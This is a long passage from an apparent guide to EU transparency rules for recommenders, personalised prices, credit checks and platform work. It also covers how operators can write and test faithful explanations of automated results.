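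The Commission could close part of this gap without a new law. Private letting and motor insurance both plausibly fall under essential private services, an area Annex III already lists, so the Commission could add them by delegated act if it found them risky enough. Parliament had placed recommenders under democratic processes, another listed area, but the Commission would find it difficult to add them there. It can add only systems intended for use in a listed area, and platforms intend their feeds for entertainment, news and conversation as much as for politics.

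## Platform, consumer and sector rules that cover part of the gap

An operator that owes no explanation under the GDPR or the AI Act may still have transparency duties under several narrower EU laws. Most require only a notice that personalisation takes place or a general account of how a system works, but a few require reasons for a particular result.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must provide | Does it explain one result? |
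|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Services that host users' content | Reasons for removing or restricting a user's post | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms, except small firms | The main reasons an advertisement reached this person | Partly |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | The main criteria of their recommenders | No, general information |
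| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | A version of each recommender without profiling | No, a choice |
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6(1)(ea) | Businesses that sell at a distance | Notice that software personalised the price | No, notice only |
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6a | Online marketplaces | The main criteria for ranking search results | No, general information |
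| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 13 | Lenders and credit intermediaries | Notice that software personalised an offer | No, notice only |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lenders | An explanation of an automated credit check | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 9 | Platforms that organise work | The main criteria for automated decisions about workers | No, general information |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Platforms that organise work | Reasons for a decision about one worker | Yes |

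The first six rules have applied for more than two years. The last four come from directives that member states had to put into effect through national law by late 2026, so people can use them only in states that have done so.

### Which services count as online platforms

The rules on advertisements and recommenders in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) (DSA) apply only to *online platforms*. Article 3 defines these as services that store information at their users' request and disseminate it to the public. Examples are social networks, video-sharing sites and marketplaces. The shoe shop is not an online platform if it sells only its own stock, because it writes the listings itself. A streaming service that licenses its films is excluded for the same reason, however large its audience.

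A minor feature that works only as part of another service does not turn that service into a platform. The DSA's preamble gives an online newspaper's comments section as an example. Customer reviews under a listing for boots probably count as a minor feature too.

A shop that lets other businesses list goods on its site becomes an online platform for those listings. The German fashion retailer Zalando contested this, but the EU's General Court ruled against it in September 2025. Zalando could not tell which of its roughly 83 million users had seen other sellers' listings, so the Commission was entitled to count them all and treat the site as a very large online platform. A retailer whose software ranks its own goods and other sellers' goods together would also find it hard to describe how it ranks the other sellers' goods without describing how it ranks its own.

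Article 19 exempts small firms from Articles 26 and 27. A firm is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and its annual turnover or balance sheet does not exceed €10 million. The exemption lasts for a year after a firm outgrows these limits, but never covers a platform that the Commission has designated as very large.

Search engines don't have to follow Article 27 either, as the law firm Freshfields points out. A 2019 regulation on fairness between platforms and businesses requires search engines to publish their main ranking criteria, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing it.

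### What a platform must disclose about its feed

Article 27, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires a platform to describe the main parameters of its recommenders in its terms and conditions. The platform must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, along with any options users have to change them. A social network might write:

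> We rank posts mainly by how likely you are to comment on them, because people who comment tend to return. We give less weight to how recent a post is. You can switch to a feed that shows only accounts you follow, newest first.

The article also requires the parameters to "explain why certain information is suggested" to the user. This probably does not entitle her to know why she saw a particular post, although the wording could be read that way, because the explanation belongs in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone. She learns from them that the likelihood of her commenting matters most, but not why the software predicted she would comment on that post.

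Platforms do not have to list every parameter, according to Freshfields. A recommender can use thousands of signals, so a complete list would not be useful. However, the platform is the first to judge which signals are important enough to mention.

Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not profile users. It need not be chronological, since ranking posts by their overall popularity involves no profiling, and it need not be the default. A user who tries both versions can see roughly how her profile affects the recommendations, which she could not learn from the terms and conditions. The platform still does not have to give her reasons for what it recommends.

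People whose posts a platform hides have a stronger right. When a hosting service restricts a post because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, Article 17 requires it to tell the author which facts it relied on and whether it used automation. Small firms are not exempt. In a separate ruling in July 2024, the Amsterdam court found that X had also failed to give Danny Mekić adequate reasons under this article for making his account harder to find. The duty does not apply when a post ranks low only because the software predicts that few people will like it.

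### Advertisements on platforms

Article 26 comes closer than any other rule for platforms to requiring reasons for a personalised result. For each advertisement, the platform must identify the advertiser and whoever paid for it, if that is someone else. It must also give "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see the advertisement and, if users can change those parameters, explain how. Users must be able to reach this information directly from the advertisement.

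Suppose the shoe shop advertises boots on a social network to women in Brussels who like hiking. If a woman asks why she sees the advertisement, the network could satisfy much of the duty by showing her those three criteria. This would not tell her which of her clicks led the network to classify her as someone who likes hiking.

The network also chooses among the women who match. If its software shows the boot advertisement mostly to those it predicts will buy, the advertiser's three criteria only partly explain why a woman saw it, since many women who never saw it also meet them. Under the DSA's preamble, platforms should give meaningful explanations of the logic used, including whether they relied on profiling. A platform that discloses only the advertiser's criteria may therefore fall short if it used its own predictions to choose much of the audience.

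The duty in Article 26 does not apply to other kinds of website. A newspaper's site could show the same woman the same advertisement for boots, targeted with the same data, without giving her that explanation. For political advertisements, Regulation (EU) 2024/900 has since October 2025 imposed a duty that applies on any website. Those who use personal data to target these advertisements online must explain the logic and main parameters of the targeting and disclose whether they used AI.

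### What courts and regulators have found

The most detailed ruling on recommender choices is the Amsterdam District Court's October 2025 decision in an urgent case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the option was hard to find, and the apps returned users to the profiled feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve the user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, for noncompliance. Meta said it would appeal.

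In June 2025, the Chinese marketplace AliExpress settled part of a European Commission case by making binding commitments, some of which covered the transparency of its recommender systems and advertising. The Commission therefore never formally decided whether the earlier disclosures had been unlawful. In February 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against the fashion marketplace Shein, partly because it suspected that Shein had not adequately disclosed its main ranking parameters or offered an accessible alternative that did not use profiling.

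The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over the public archive of advertisements that very large platforms must keep. X's archive omitted what the advertisements were about and who had paid for them, and searches took too long. These defects make it harder for researchers to study targeting across many users. The fine did not concern the notices to individuals required by Article 26 of the Digital Services Act.

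These cases mostly concerned whether information or a setting existed and whether people could find it. Checking whether a published list of criteria matches the software is harder because it requires access to the system. The DSA gives that access to independent auditors, who must examine each very large platform every year. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, which weakens the check, though it must publish the audit report. Smaller platforms must also make the Article 27 disclosure, but the DSA does not require them to be audited.

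### Personalised prices

A business that sells to consumers at a distance must tell them, before they are bound by the contract, if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price. This rule, Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive, has applied since May 2022. It does not require the business to disclose which data it used or whether the customer is paying more than other people.

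Prices that change with demand do not require a notice if they are the same for everyone at a given moment. The directive covers purchases in a physical shop only in special cases and excludes most passenger transport, so an airline that personalises a fare does not have to give a notice under this article. A similar rule has applied to financial services sold at a distance since June 2026, but more specific EU rules on what customers must be told before signing take precedence over it. Insurance has such rules, so a motor insurer may not have to give the notice.

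The article does not mention personal discounts, but consumer authorities have treated them as personalised prices. After the Swedish and Dutch authorities investigated the dating app Tinder, it promised in 2024 to tell users that software personalises its discounts and why they were receiving one, for instance because they had shown no interest at the standard price. The article does not require businesses to give a reason. Tinder made the promise to settle a case, so it does not bind other businesses, but it shows that a business can give a short, specific reason for a discount.

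### Search rankings in marketplaces

Article 6a of the same directive requires an online marketplace to disclose the main parameters that determine how it ranks offers in response to a search, and their relative importance. The information must be easy to reach from the results page. Unlike the DSA, the directive does not exempt small firms, so this duty also applies to a marketplace with ten employees.

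The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive imposes a similar duty on any business that lets consumers search for products from different sellers, including comparison sites where consumers cannot buy anything. According to the preamble to the 2019 directive that introduced both duties, the description need not be adapted to each search. A business can therefore point to a general page when a customer asks why one pair of boots came third. Neither duty covers recommendations that appear without a search, or searches of a single shop's own stock.

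AI assistants may fall under the wider duty. If a user asks an assistant for winter boots and it lists pairs from several shops, it is letting the user search for products from different sellers. The provider would then have to disclose its main ranking criteria, unless the assistant counts as a search engine, which the duty exempts. The directive predates such assistants, so a provider cannot be confident that a court would apply the exemption.

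Consumer law also applies to voluntary explanations. A false statement is a misleading practice if it is likely to influence a consumer's decision about a purchase. The shop could therefore break the law if it tells a customer that it chose a pair "because they match your style" when its software ranked the pairs by profit margin.

### Automated credit checks

The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, gives borrowers a right that is easier to use than the GDPR's. Where a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing", the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment from the lender, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also respond and request a review.

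A bank employee who reads the application and makes a real decision may take the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the customer keeps her right under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive because the assessment still "involves" automated processing. She can ask the lender to explain the assessment, and it must do so even if it bought the score from a credit agency, so it needs a contract that requires the agency to supply the reasons. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay and disclose that the assessment was automated, if it was.

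Article 13 requires only a notice for personalised offers made before the customer applies. A lender that advertises a loan at 7.9 per cent to one visitor and 9.9 per cent to another has to disclose that automated processing produced the offer, but not why the two visitors were offered different rates. Someone who then applies can use Article 18 to ask about the credit assessment.

The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" schemes, but not mortgages. It also does not help a customer like CK, whom an Austrian phone operator turned down, because a contract for a continuing service is not a credit agreement when the customer pays in instalments as she receives the service. She would still have to rely on the GDPR.

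Member states had to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private lender, so borrowers in a country that has not yet implemented this one cannot rely on Article 18 alone against their bank. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

### Decisions about platform workers

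About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, entitles them to a general account of the software that manages them and to reasons for individual decisions. It covers employees and the self-employed, with one exception described below.

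Suppose a courier usually receives nine delivery offers on a Friday evening and one week receives four. Article 9 entitles her to a written description of the system, which might say that it considers distance, customer ratings and how often couriers accept offers, with acceptance counting most. The platform must provide this description by her first working day and again before any change that affects her working conditions. Under Article 11 she can ask why she received fewer offers that Friday, and an adequate answer might be that her acceptance rate had fallen to 62 per cent the day before.

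The right covers decisions that a system takes or supports, provided they significantly affect the worker. The directive's examples include access to assignments and the pricing of individual assignments, so the threshold is much easier to meet than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. Workers can also discuss the reasons with a contact person who has the authority to clarify them, and platforms must answer requests for review in writing within two weeks.

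Stricter rules apply when a platform suspends or closes a worker's account. A human must make the decision, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day it takes effect. The worker is entitled to these reasons even though a human decides, because software supported the decision.

Article 11 does not protect *business users*, meaning traders who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. A self-employed plumber who finds customers through a website may be a business user. The 2019 regulation on platforms and businesses requires a platform to give these traders reasons when it restricts or closes their account, but only general information about how it ranks them.

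Once national law is in place, breaches of Articles 7 to 11 can attract fines up to the GDPR's higher maximum. Only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, as *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) identifies them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. In the other 23 countries, couriers still depend mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

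### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules for digital markets. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. The new rules would not apply until a year after the regulation enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

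The proposal's two articles on personalisation would ban certain practices but would not require anyone to explain the personalisation that remains legal. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, or if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. The DSA already bans this on online platforms, so Article 12 would matter for other traders, such as the shoe shop on its own site. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

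Traders would not have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This avoids extra surveillance, but it also means that the ban would hardly restrict a trader that knows little about its customers. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader prohibition on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The blog found no such prohibition in Article 12.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances, and not only age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. They leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough against personalised prices. It would also confirm that continuing to use a service is a consumer decision that a trader can unlawfully influence. A false explanation of a free social media feed would then be easier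 to challenge as misleading, because it might keep someone scrolling even if she buys nothing.

The duty to disclose search ranking criteria should survive, because the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries over the substance of the existing rules on misleading omissions. The wording of the notice about personalised prices could still change, because a companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which requires that notice.

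Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the package still leaves too much of the work to users. The same criticism applies to relying on explanations, which help only people who read them and can act on them. If a practice is harmful enough, a ban protects everyone else too. Nobody proposes to ban an ordinary ranking of boots, and an explanation of it still helps customers who want one.

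### Tools that still carry no explanation duty

When a tool makes no Article 22 decision and its use is outside Annex III, its operator may still owe a GDPR notice. But none of the rules above requires an explanation, either of the system or of one result, for:

- a shop's recommendations from its own stock
- a streaming service's suggestions from films or music it licenses
- an AI assistant's answers based on stored memories, unless it searches for products from different sellers
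- personalised prices and discounts, for which the seller normally owes only a notice that they are personalised
- targeted commercial advertising on websites that are not online platforms
- feeds and commercial advertisements on platforms run by small firms
- motor insurance premiums that differ too little to have a significant effect
- a private landlord's score for something other than payment, if a person really decides

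## Choosing what to explain when the law does not require it

Operators of these tools can choose whether to explain their results. A *voluntary explanation* helps only if the reader can act on it, so an operator should first consider what people might want to do and how a wrong result could harm them. A private landlord who scores applicants on how noisy they are likely to be has a strong reason to explain each score, because a mistake can lose someone a flat. An online bookshop that recommends books from its own stock has a weaker reason, since a customer can ignore a bad suggestion.

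### What people can do with an explanation

CK, the phone customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, wanted to understand how the agency had calculated her score and correct the basis for it if necessary, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Other people have different aims, so an explanation that helps one person can be useless to another.

| Aim | What the person needs to know | Example |
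|---|---|---|
| Correct wrong data | Which data the operator used and where it got them | "Your last landlord reported two complaints about noise." |
| Change the result | A change within their power that would alter it | "If you mark the beekeeping guide as a gift, we will stop using it to suggest books." |
| Contest the result | The reasons, and who can reverse it | "Your noise score was too high. You can ask the landlord to reconsider." |
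| Judge whether to rely on it | What the software aims for and whose interests it serves | "We move up books on which we earn more." |
| Decide whether to leave | What the operator does with data, and what people cannot switch off | "We always use your purchases to choose what you see." |

Accurate data can lead to a wrong conclusion. If a customer buys a beekeeping guide for her father, the shop's record of the purchase is accurate, but she does not keep bees. She would find nothing to correct in a copy of her data. She needs to know that the shop is using that purchase to guess her interests.

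Publishers may also want to know why their books never reach the first page. They could use the explanation to manipulate the ranking, which customers have little reason to do. The shop can therefore tell customers a good deal about how it uses their data without giving publishers the ranking formula.

### Five forms and their costs

The explanation that takes the least work is a general account of the system, which the operator writes once and updates when the software changes. It can help people decide whether to rely on a service or leave it. YouTube, for example, explains that it bases homepage recommendations mainly on what a person has watched, and suggestions for what to play next mainly on the video now playing. A viewer still cannot tell from this which past video led to a particular suggestion.

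A "why am I seeing this" note gives a reason for one result. The software has to record that reason when it makes the recommendation, and someone has to decide which of many influences to show in the one line available. TikTok (2022) introduced a button that shows users reasons why it recommended a video. Social Media Today noted that the reasons came with the words "may include". A list of reasons that may apply is unlikely to be wrong, but it tells users little about why they were shown the video.

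A list of influential factors is more complete than a short note, and it can expose a wrong inference that the note would leave out. It also takes more work to produce, especially when factors interact. If a customer's age matters only in combination with her postcode, there is no single correct way to divide the influence between them. A long list can also hide the one factor a person would object to.

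Counterfactual explanations are easier to act on, but the operator has to rerun the system to produce them and choose which of many possible changes to mention. The operator could choose a true explanation that makes it look good.

Controls let people test for themselves how their data affects what they are shown. Amazon's *Improve Your Recommendations* describes a switch beside each past purchase, labelled "Use this item for recommendations". A customer who bought a beekeeping guide can turn it off, refresh the page and see what changes. This test is more convincing than a statement she has to take on trust, but she has to run it herself, and the page may also change because the shop has new stock. Less precise controls are more disruptive. Someone who turns off their YouTube history to see how it affects the homepage may lose the recommendations there altogether.

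### What companies disclose now

Meta publishes unusually detailed general accounts of its AI systems, which it calls system cards. One of them, *Instagram Feed AI system*, covers posts from accounts that a person follows. According to the June 2026 version, a lightweight model selects about 700 posts, and the system then scores about 500 of them for relevance and ranks them. Meta lists ten predictions that help select posts, including how likely the person is to share a post in a private message, and gives some of the signals behind each prediction.

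The list is most useful to someone deciding how far to trust the feed. Meta says the aim is to find what people will consider valuable and relevant, but one of the ten predictions is how likely the first post is to keep them in the feed. Meta does not say how much weight it gives this prediction relative to the other nine. One signal is a person's "Reels-watch-time group", but Meta does not define the groups or tell readers which one they are in. The card also leaves out advertisements and suggested posts from other accounts, which different systems select.

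Meta must disclose its main ranking criteria in the EU, but it has gone further with individual posts. In a June 2026 update to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), Meta announced that users could see and edit an AI-generated summary of their interests throughout the app, so far only in English. Some recommended posts now carry a label, such as "From Running", that identifies the interest behind the recommendation. The label doesn't explain why Instagram inferred that interest or ranked the post above others about running.

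An Engadget reporter tried an earlier version of Instagram's tool for personalizing Reels and found that recommendations adapted surprisingly quickly to new topics (*Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding, and the tool offered no way to ask for fewer advertisements. The wrong label is an argument for specific explanations, because the reporter could see a mistake that a phrase like "based on your activity" would have hidden.

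Companies that offer AI assistants face a similar choice when the assistants use stored memories. OpenAI may display a list called "Sources" below a personalised ChatGPT answer, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*. The list can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected e-mails, and users can correct or delete some of them. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. It shows only some of the past chats that the model searches, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations*.

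Such a list would help the woman whose assistant suggested only cheap boots in December because she had mentioned in March that she was saving for a house. If the March chat appears under the answer, she can work out what happened, but the list does not show that the assistant left out better boots. She could ask again in a temporary chat with personalisation switched off and compare the answers. One comparison would not be conclusive, since an assistant can answer the same question differently each time.

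Streaming services mostly publish general accounts of how their recommendations work. Netflix lists the factors it uses, such as viewing history, time of day and device, and states that its recommendations do not take age or gender into account. An auditor with access to the system could check that claim. But viewing history often differs between men and women, so the recommendations could still differ by gender even if the claim is true.

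Spotify is more open about its commercial interests. It explains that artists and labels can select songs for a programme called Discovery Mode, which makes Spotify more likely to recommend those songs in return for a commission on some of the resulting streams. Listeners who read this learn that money can influence recommendations, but they cannot tell whether it influenced the song they are hearing, so they do not know whether to discount that recommendation.

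### Voluntary codes under the AI Act

*Article 95* of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct for companies that want to do more than the Act requires. One kind of code would apply some or all of the technical requirements for high-risk systems to other systems. These requirements include clear instructions for deployers, so a bookshop could benefit if its software vendor followed such a code. But they do not include the notices in Article 26 or the right to an explanation in Article 86, so the shop's customers would not gain either.

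The other kind of code can cover any AI system and bind deployers as well as providers. It needs clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. The suggested subjects include AI literacy, environmental impact and the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI, which call for systems to be explainable. Other subjects are allowed, so a code could include a promise to explain recommendations, and one indicator could be the share of explanations that match the software's records.

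Under Article 95 of the AI Act, a company can draw up a voluntary code of conduct, alone or with customers, campaigners and academics. As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have adopted one, although a company could have done so without attracting much notice. The code of practice on AI-generated content does not count, because the European Commission published it to support binding duties under Article 50.

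Companies have little incentive to be the first to adopt a voluntary code. The main benefit of signing the Article 50 code is that it gives companies an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. A code under Article 95 can't offer this because there is no duty to comply with. A bookshop with its own code would mostly gain its customers' trust, and it would take on some legal risk.

### When a voluntary statement becomes binding

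A company that chooses to explain its recommendations must do so truthfully. EU consumer law prohibits misleading omissions as well as false statements, so an explanation that leaves out important information customers need to make a decision can be unlawful even if every word is true. Customers harmed by a misleading practice can claim remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, under conditions that national law sets.

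The law is strictest about hidden payments. If a publisher pays for a higher place in the search results and the bookshop does not disclose this, the practice is unfair in all circumstances. That ban covers only search results, so an undisclosed payment for a place among the recommendations would fall under the general rules on misleading omissions.

A published promise can bind a company too. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2005), breaking a commitment in a code of conduct is misleading if the company told customers that the code binds it, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to influence a customer's decision. For example, "We never use your age to recommend books" is firm and verifiable, while "We try to be open about our recommendations" is only an aspiration.

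The directive's definition of a "code owner" includes a single trader, so a code can be a set of rules that one company writes for itself. A sentence on the bookshop's help page is probably not a code, but a false statement about its own practices can be misleading anyway. The European Union bans some claims about codes without requiring proof that they influenced customers. A company may not falsely claim that it has signed a code or that a public body has endorsed one.

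Contract law may also hold online services to the explanations they promise. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a service must have the qualities that customers can reasonably expect, taking into account the company's public statements. If a music service advertises that it explains every recommendation and then stops, a subscriber could argue that the service no longer conforms to the contract. The bookshop's customers would struggle to make this argument, because they buy a book, and a missing explanation does not make the book defective.

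The GDPR's principles of fairness and transparency cover the use of personal data generally, even when nobody buys anything. A controller that misdescribes how it uses personal data therefore probably breaches them, even if it had no duty to describe that use. Suppose a bookshop recommends a book about depression because a customer has been reading about antidepressants, but tells her the reason is that she likes psychology. She might have objected to the profiling if she had known the real reason. The shop should also keep a record of its explanations, in case a regulator asks for proof that they were fair.

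The bookshop can later stop giving explanations if it also withdraws its promise and has not made the explanations part of a contract.

### Reasons not to explain

Some companies fear that people will use explanations to manipulate their systems. Meta declined to detail the signals it uses to filter out low-quality or harmful posts because doing so might help people get around its rules, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Explains How AI Determines What You See on Instagram* (2023). That is a good reason to keep those signals secret, but it does not justify keeping everything secret. At the same time, Meta announced in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it was releasing the "vast majority" of the signals it used to rank Facebook posts from people's own networks.

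A similar argument applies to trade secrets. One customer's reasons reveal little about a model, but a competitor could open thousands of accounts and reconstruct part of it from the explanations. The bookshop can limit how many explanations each account receives and leave out the exact weights. Because the explanation is voluntary, the bookshop can withhold the weights without an authority's approval, but protecting a trade secret does not justify giving a customer a false reason.

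Explanations can also expose other people. Many recommenders compare customers with one another, as Amazon's *Recommendations* describes. "Customers who bought this also bought that" is harmless when it refers to hundreds of people. But if only one other person has bought a rare village history, a neighbour who knows about that purchase could find out what else that person reads. The shop can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of buyers before it gives such a reason. A customer may also need privacy from her own family. An explanation on a shared tablet that mentions a beekeeping guide could spoil her father's present. The shop could show reasons only when she asks for them.

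The most serious objection to giving an explanation is that it can make people trust a recommendation more than they should. A customer who reads that a book matches her interests may assume that the software has judged it to be good, when it has only counted what other people bought. The shop can tell her this, but she may not take it in. When little is at stake, giving no explanation is better than giving one that nobody has checked. The case for explaining is stronger for the landlord's noise score, because an applicant who gets no explanation cannot discover that the score is based on someone else's complaint record.

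### Three notes for one book

Suppose a customer of the bookshop bought three crime novels in the spring and the beekeeping guide in November. In December the shop's software scores each book and puts the one with the highest score, a guide to keeping hens, at the top of her page. A crime novel comes second.

| Reason for the points | Guide to keeping hens | Crime novel |
|---|---|---|
| Customers often buy it with the beekeeping guide | 35 | 0 |
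| Customers often buy it with the three crime novels | 0 | 45 |
| She viewed a gardening book last week | 5 | 0 |
| The shop earns more on it than on most books | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 45 |

A vague note might read:

> We recommend this book based on your activity and other factors.

This is true, but the shop could put the same sentence under every book on the page. The customer cannot tell that the gift is the reason, and "other factors" hides the shop's profit.

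A misleading note might read:

> You bought a beekeeping guide, so we found the book in our shop that suits you best.

She did buy the guide, and that affected the ranking. But the points from her own behaviour total 40 for the hen guide and 45 for the crime novel, so the software had estimated that the novel suited her better. The shop's profit reversed the order. If the note is likely to persuade customers to buy the book, it probably breaches consumer law.

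A good note might read:

> We put this book first partly because you bought a beekeeping guide in November, and customers who buy that guide often buy this book too, and partly because we earn more on this book than on most others. If either reason had been missing, a crime novel would have come first. The gardening book you viewed last week did not change the order. Our software does not measure how good a book is. If the beekeeping guide was a gift, you can tell us to ignore it.

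This note is modelled on the standard for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, as the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised it in its press release. The customer learns which of her data the shop used, how it used them and what would have changed the result, in ordinary words and without the points.

The bookshop has to adapt the standard in two ways. It need not offer a review by an employee, because the customer can ignore the book, and a switch for the gift is more useful to her. It should also mention its profit, although profit is not personal data. A shop that treated the standard as a checklist of personal data would describe the purchase and the gardening page accurately but omit profit, which was one of the two things that decided the order.

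Most customers would not read a note this long under every book. The shop could print "You bought a beekeeping guide, and we earn more on this book" below the title and put the rest behind a link. The short version should keep both reasons, because many people will read nothing else.

The software needs to save the points when it ranks the books. If the customer asks in January, after buying two more crime novels, points recalculated then would explain a different page from the one the customer saw. If the shop uses a language model to word the notes, it should give the model the saved points and allow no other reasons. Otherwise the model could write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the ranking.

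Most real recommenders are more complex than a sum of four numbers, so most shops would have to rerun the ranking without a particular purchase to find out whether it affected the recommendation. A shop that buys its recommender needs the vendor to make these reruns possible. If the vendor will not, the shop should publish a general account of the system and leave out the individual notes, because they would only be guesses.

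## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

An operator that explains its results has to check both whether the explanation identifies what caused the result and whether it helps the person who reads it. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it meets the first condition. A streaming service might truthfully tell a viewer that it recommended a film because the 17th number in her profile is high, but that would not help her. "You like thrillers" is easy to understand, but it is not faithful if the service recommended the film because the licence was cheap.

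### Why two methods can give different reasons

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for a score among the pieces of data that went into it. A counterfactual explanation of a recommendation instead identifies a set of past interactions "whose removal changes the recommendation outcome" (*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, 2026).

Suppose the service recommends a film about a stranded astronaut to a viewer who has watched two space documentaries and a survival drama. The film starts with 10 points. The software adds 40 if she has watched at least one space documentary and 20 if she has watched a survival drama. The film therefore scores 70, and it needs 45 to reach her top ten. Three ways of attributing the score give three different answers:

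| Method | First documentary | Second documentary | Survival drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one item and see how far the score falls | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Start with an empty history and add one item | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Average the item's effect over every order of adding the three | 20 | 20 | 20 |

All three rows are correct. Either documentary was sufficient on its own to earn the 40 points, so neither was necessary. The averages in the last row are called Shapley values, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, and they add up to the 60 points that her history contributed.

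A counterfactual search shows what put the film on her page. Without the drama, the film would have scored 50 and stayed in the top ten, but without the two documentaries it would have scored 30 and dropped out. A service that used the first method would have named the drama, which made no difference to whether she saw the film.

Real attribution methods also differ in less visible ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces disagreements between methods to five technical choices, including how a method defines the absence of a piece of data and what baseline it uses. A lender's baseline could be the average applicant or someone it only just accepted, and an applicant's income might count against her under one baseline but not the other.

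*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that leading explanation methods often disagree and that data scientists had no principled way to resolve the conflict. Across six methods and four tasks, Sarpong and Commey found a median correlation below 0.5 between two rankings of the same factors, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An operator could exploit this disagreement by picking the method that gives the most flattering reasons. It should therefore choose a method and a baseline before it sees the results, and record both.

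### A removal test on 1,000 profiles

The operator can check an explanation produced by any method by deleting the stated reason and running the recommender again. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) uses a formal version of this test, which records whether an item drops out of the top recommendations.

Suppose the streaming service picks 1,000 profiles at random. Each profile's top ten includes a film with a note that names one past viewing as the reason. The service freezes its software and catalogue and reruns every profile unchanged to check that the lists stay the same. It then deletes the named viewing from each profile and reruns the profile. Finally, it restores that viewing, deletes a different one at random from the same history, and reruns the profile.

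| | Film leaves after random deletion | Film stays after random deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film leaves after deletion of the stated reason | 70 | 550 | 620 |
| Film stays after deletion of the stated reason | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The film left the top ten in 62 per cent of profiles when the service deleted the viewing given as the reason, and in 9 per cent when it deleted a random viewing. The difference is 53 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The viewings cited in the notes therefore affect the recommendation much more than a typical viewing does. If both rates had been about 9 per cent, the stated reasons would have been no better than reasons picked at random.

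The result does not prove that the 620 notes are good or that the other 380 are false. In 70 of the 620 profiles, the film also left the top ten after the random deletion, so it may have ranked so near the bottom of the list that almost any change would have removed it. In the other 380, a different viewing may have kept the film in the top ten after the named one was deleted, as with the two documentaries. The service can examine those cases by deleting the named viewing together with similar ones and comparing the result with what happens when it deletes the same number of random viewings.

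The random comparison can also make the notes look better than they are. If the software gives more weight to recent viewings and the notes always name a recent viewing, the notes will beat a random choice even when they name the wrong one. Comparing the named viewing with another from the same week would be a stricter test.

A more serious limitation is that deleting the stated reasons cannot reveal unstated ones. If the service favours films with cheap licences, every note could pass the test without mentioning that preference. The service would have to switch the preference off and rerun the profiles to see how often the result changes.

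The test also leaves the trained model unchanged, although the model may have learned from the deleted viewing. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore retrains the model without the stated reason. This comes closer to showing what would have happened if the viewer had never watched the documentary, but it takes much more computation. A rerun without retraining is enough to check a promise such as "we will stop using this viewing" if the service keeps that promise without retraining the model.

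### Audits of advertisement explanations

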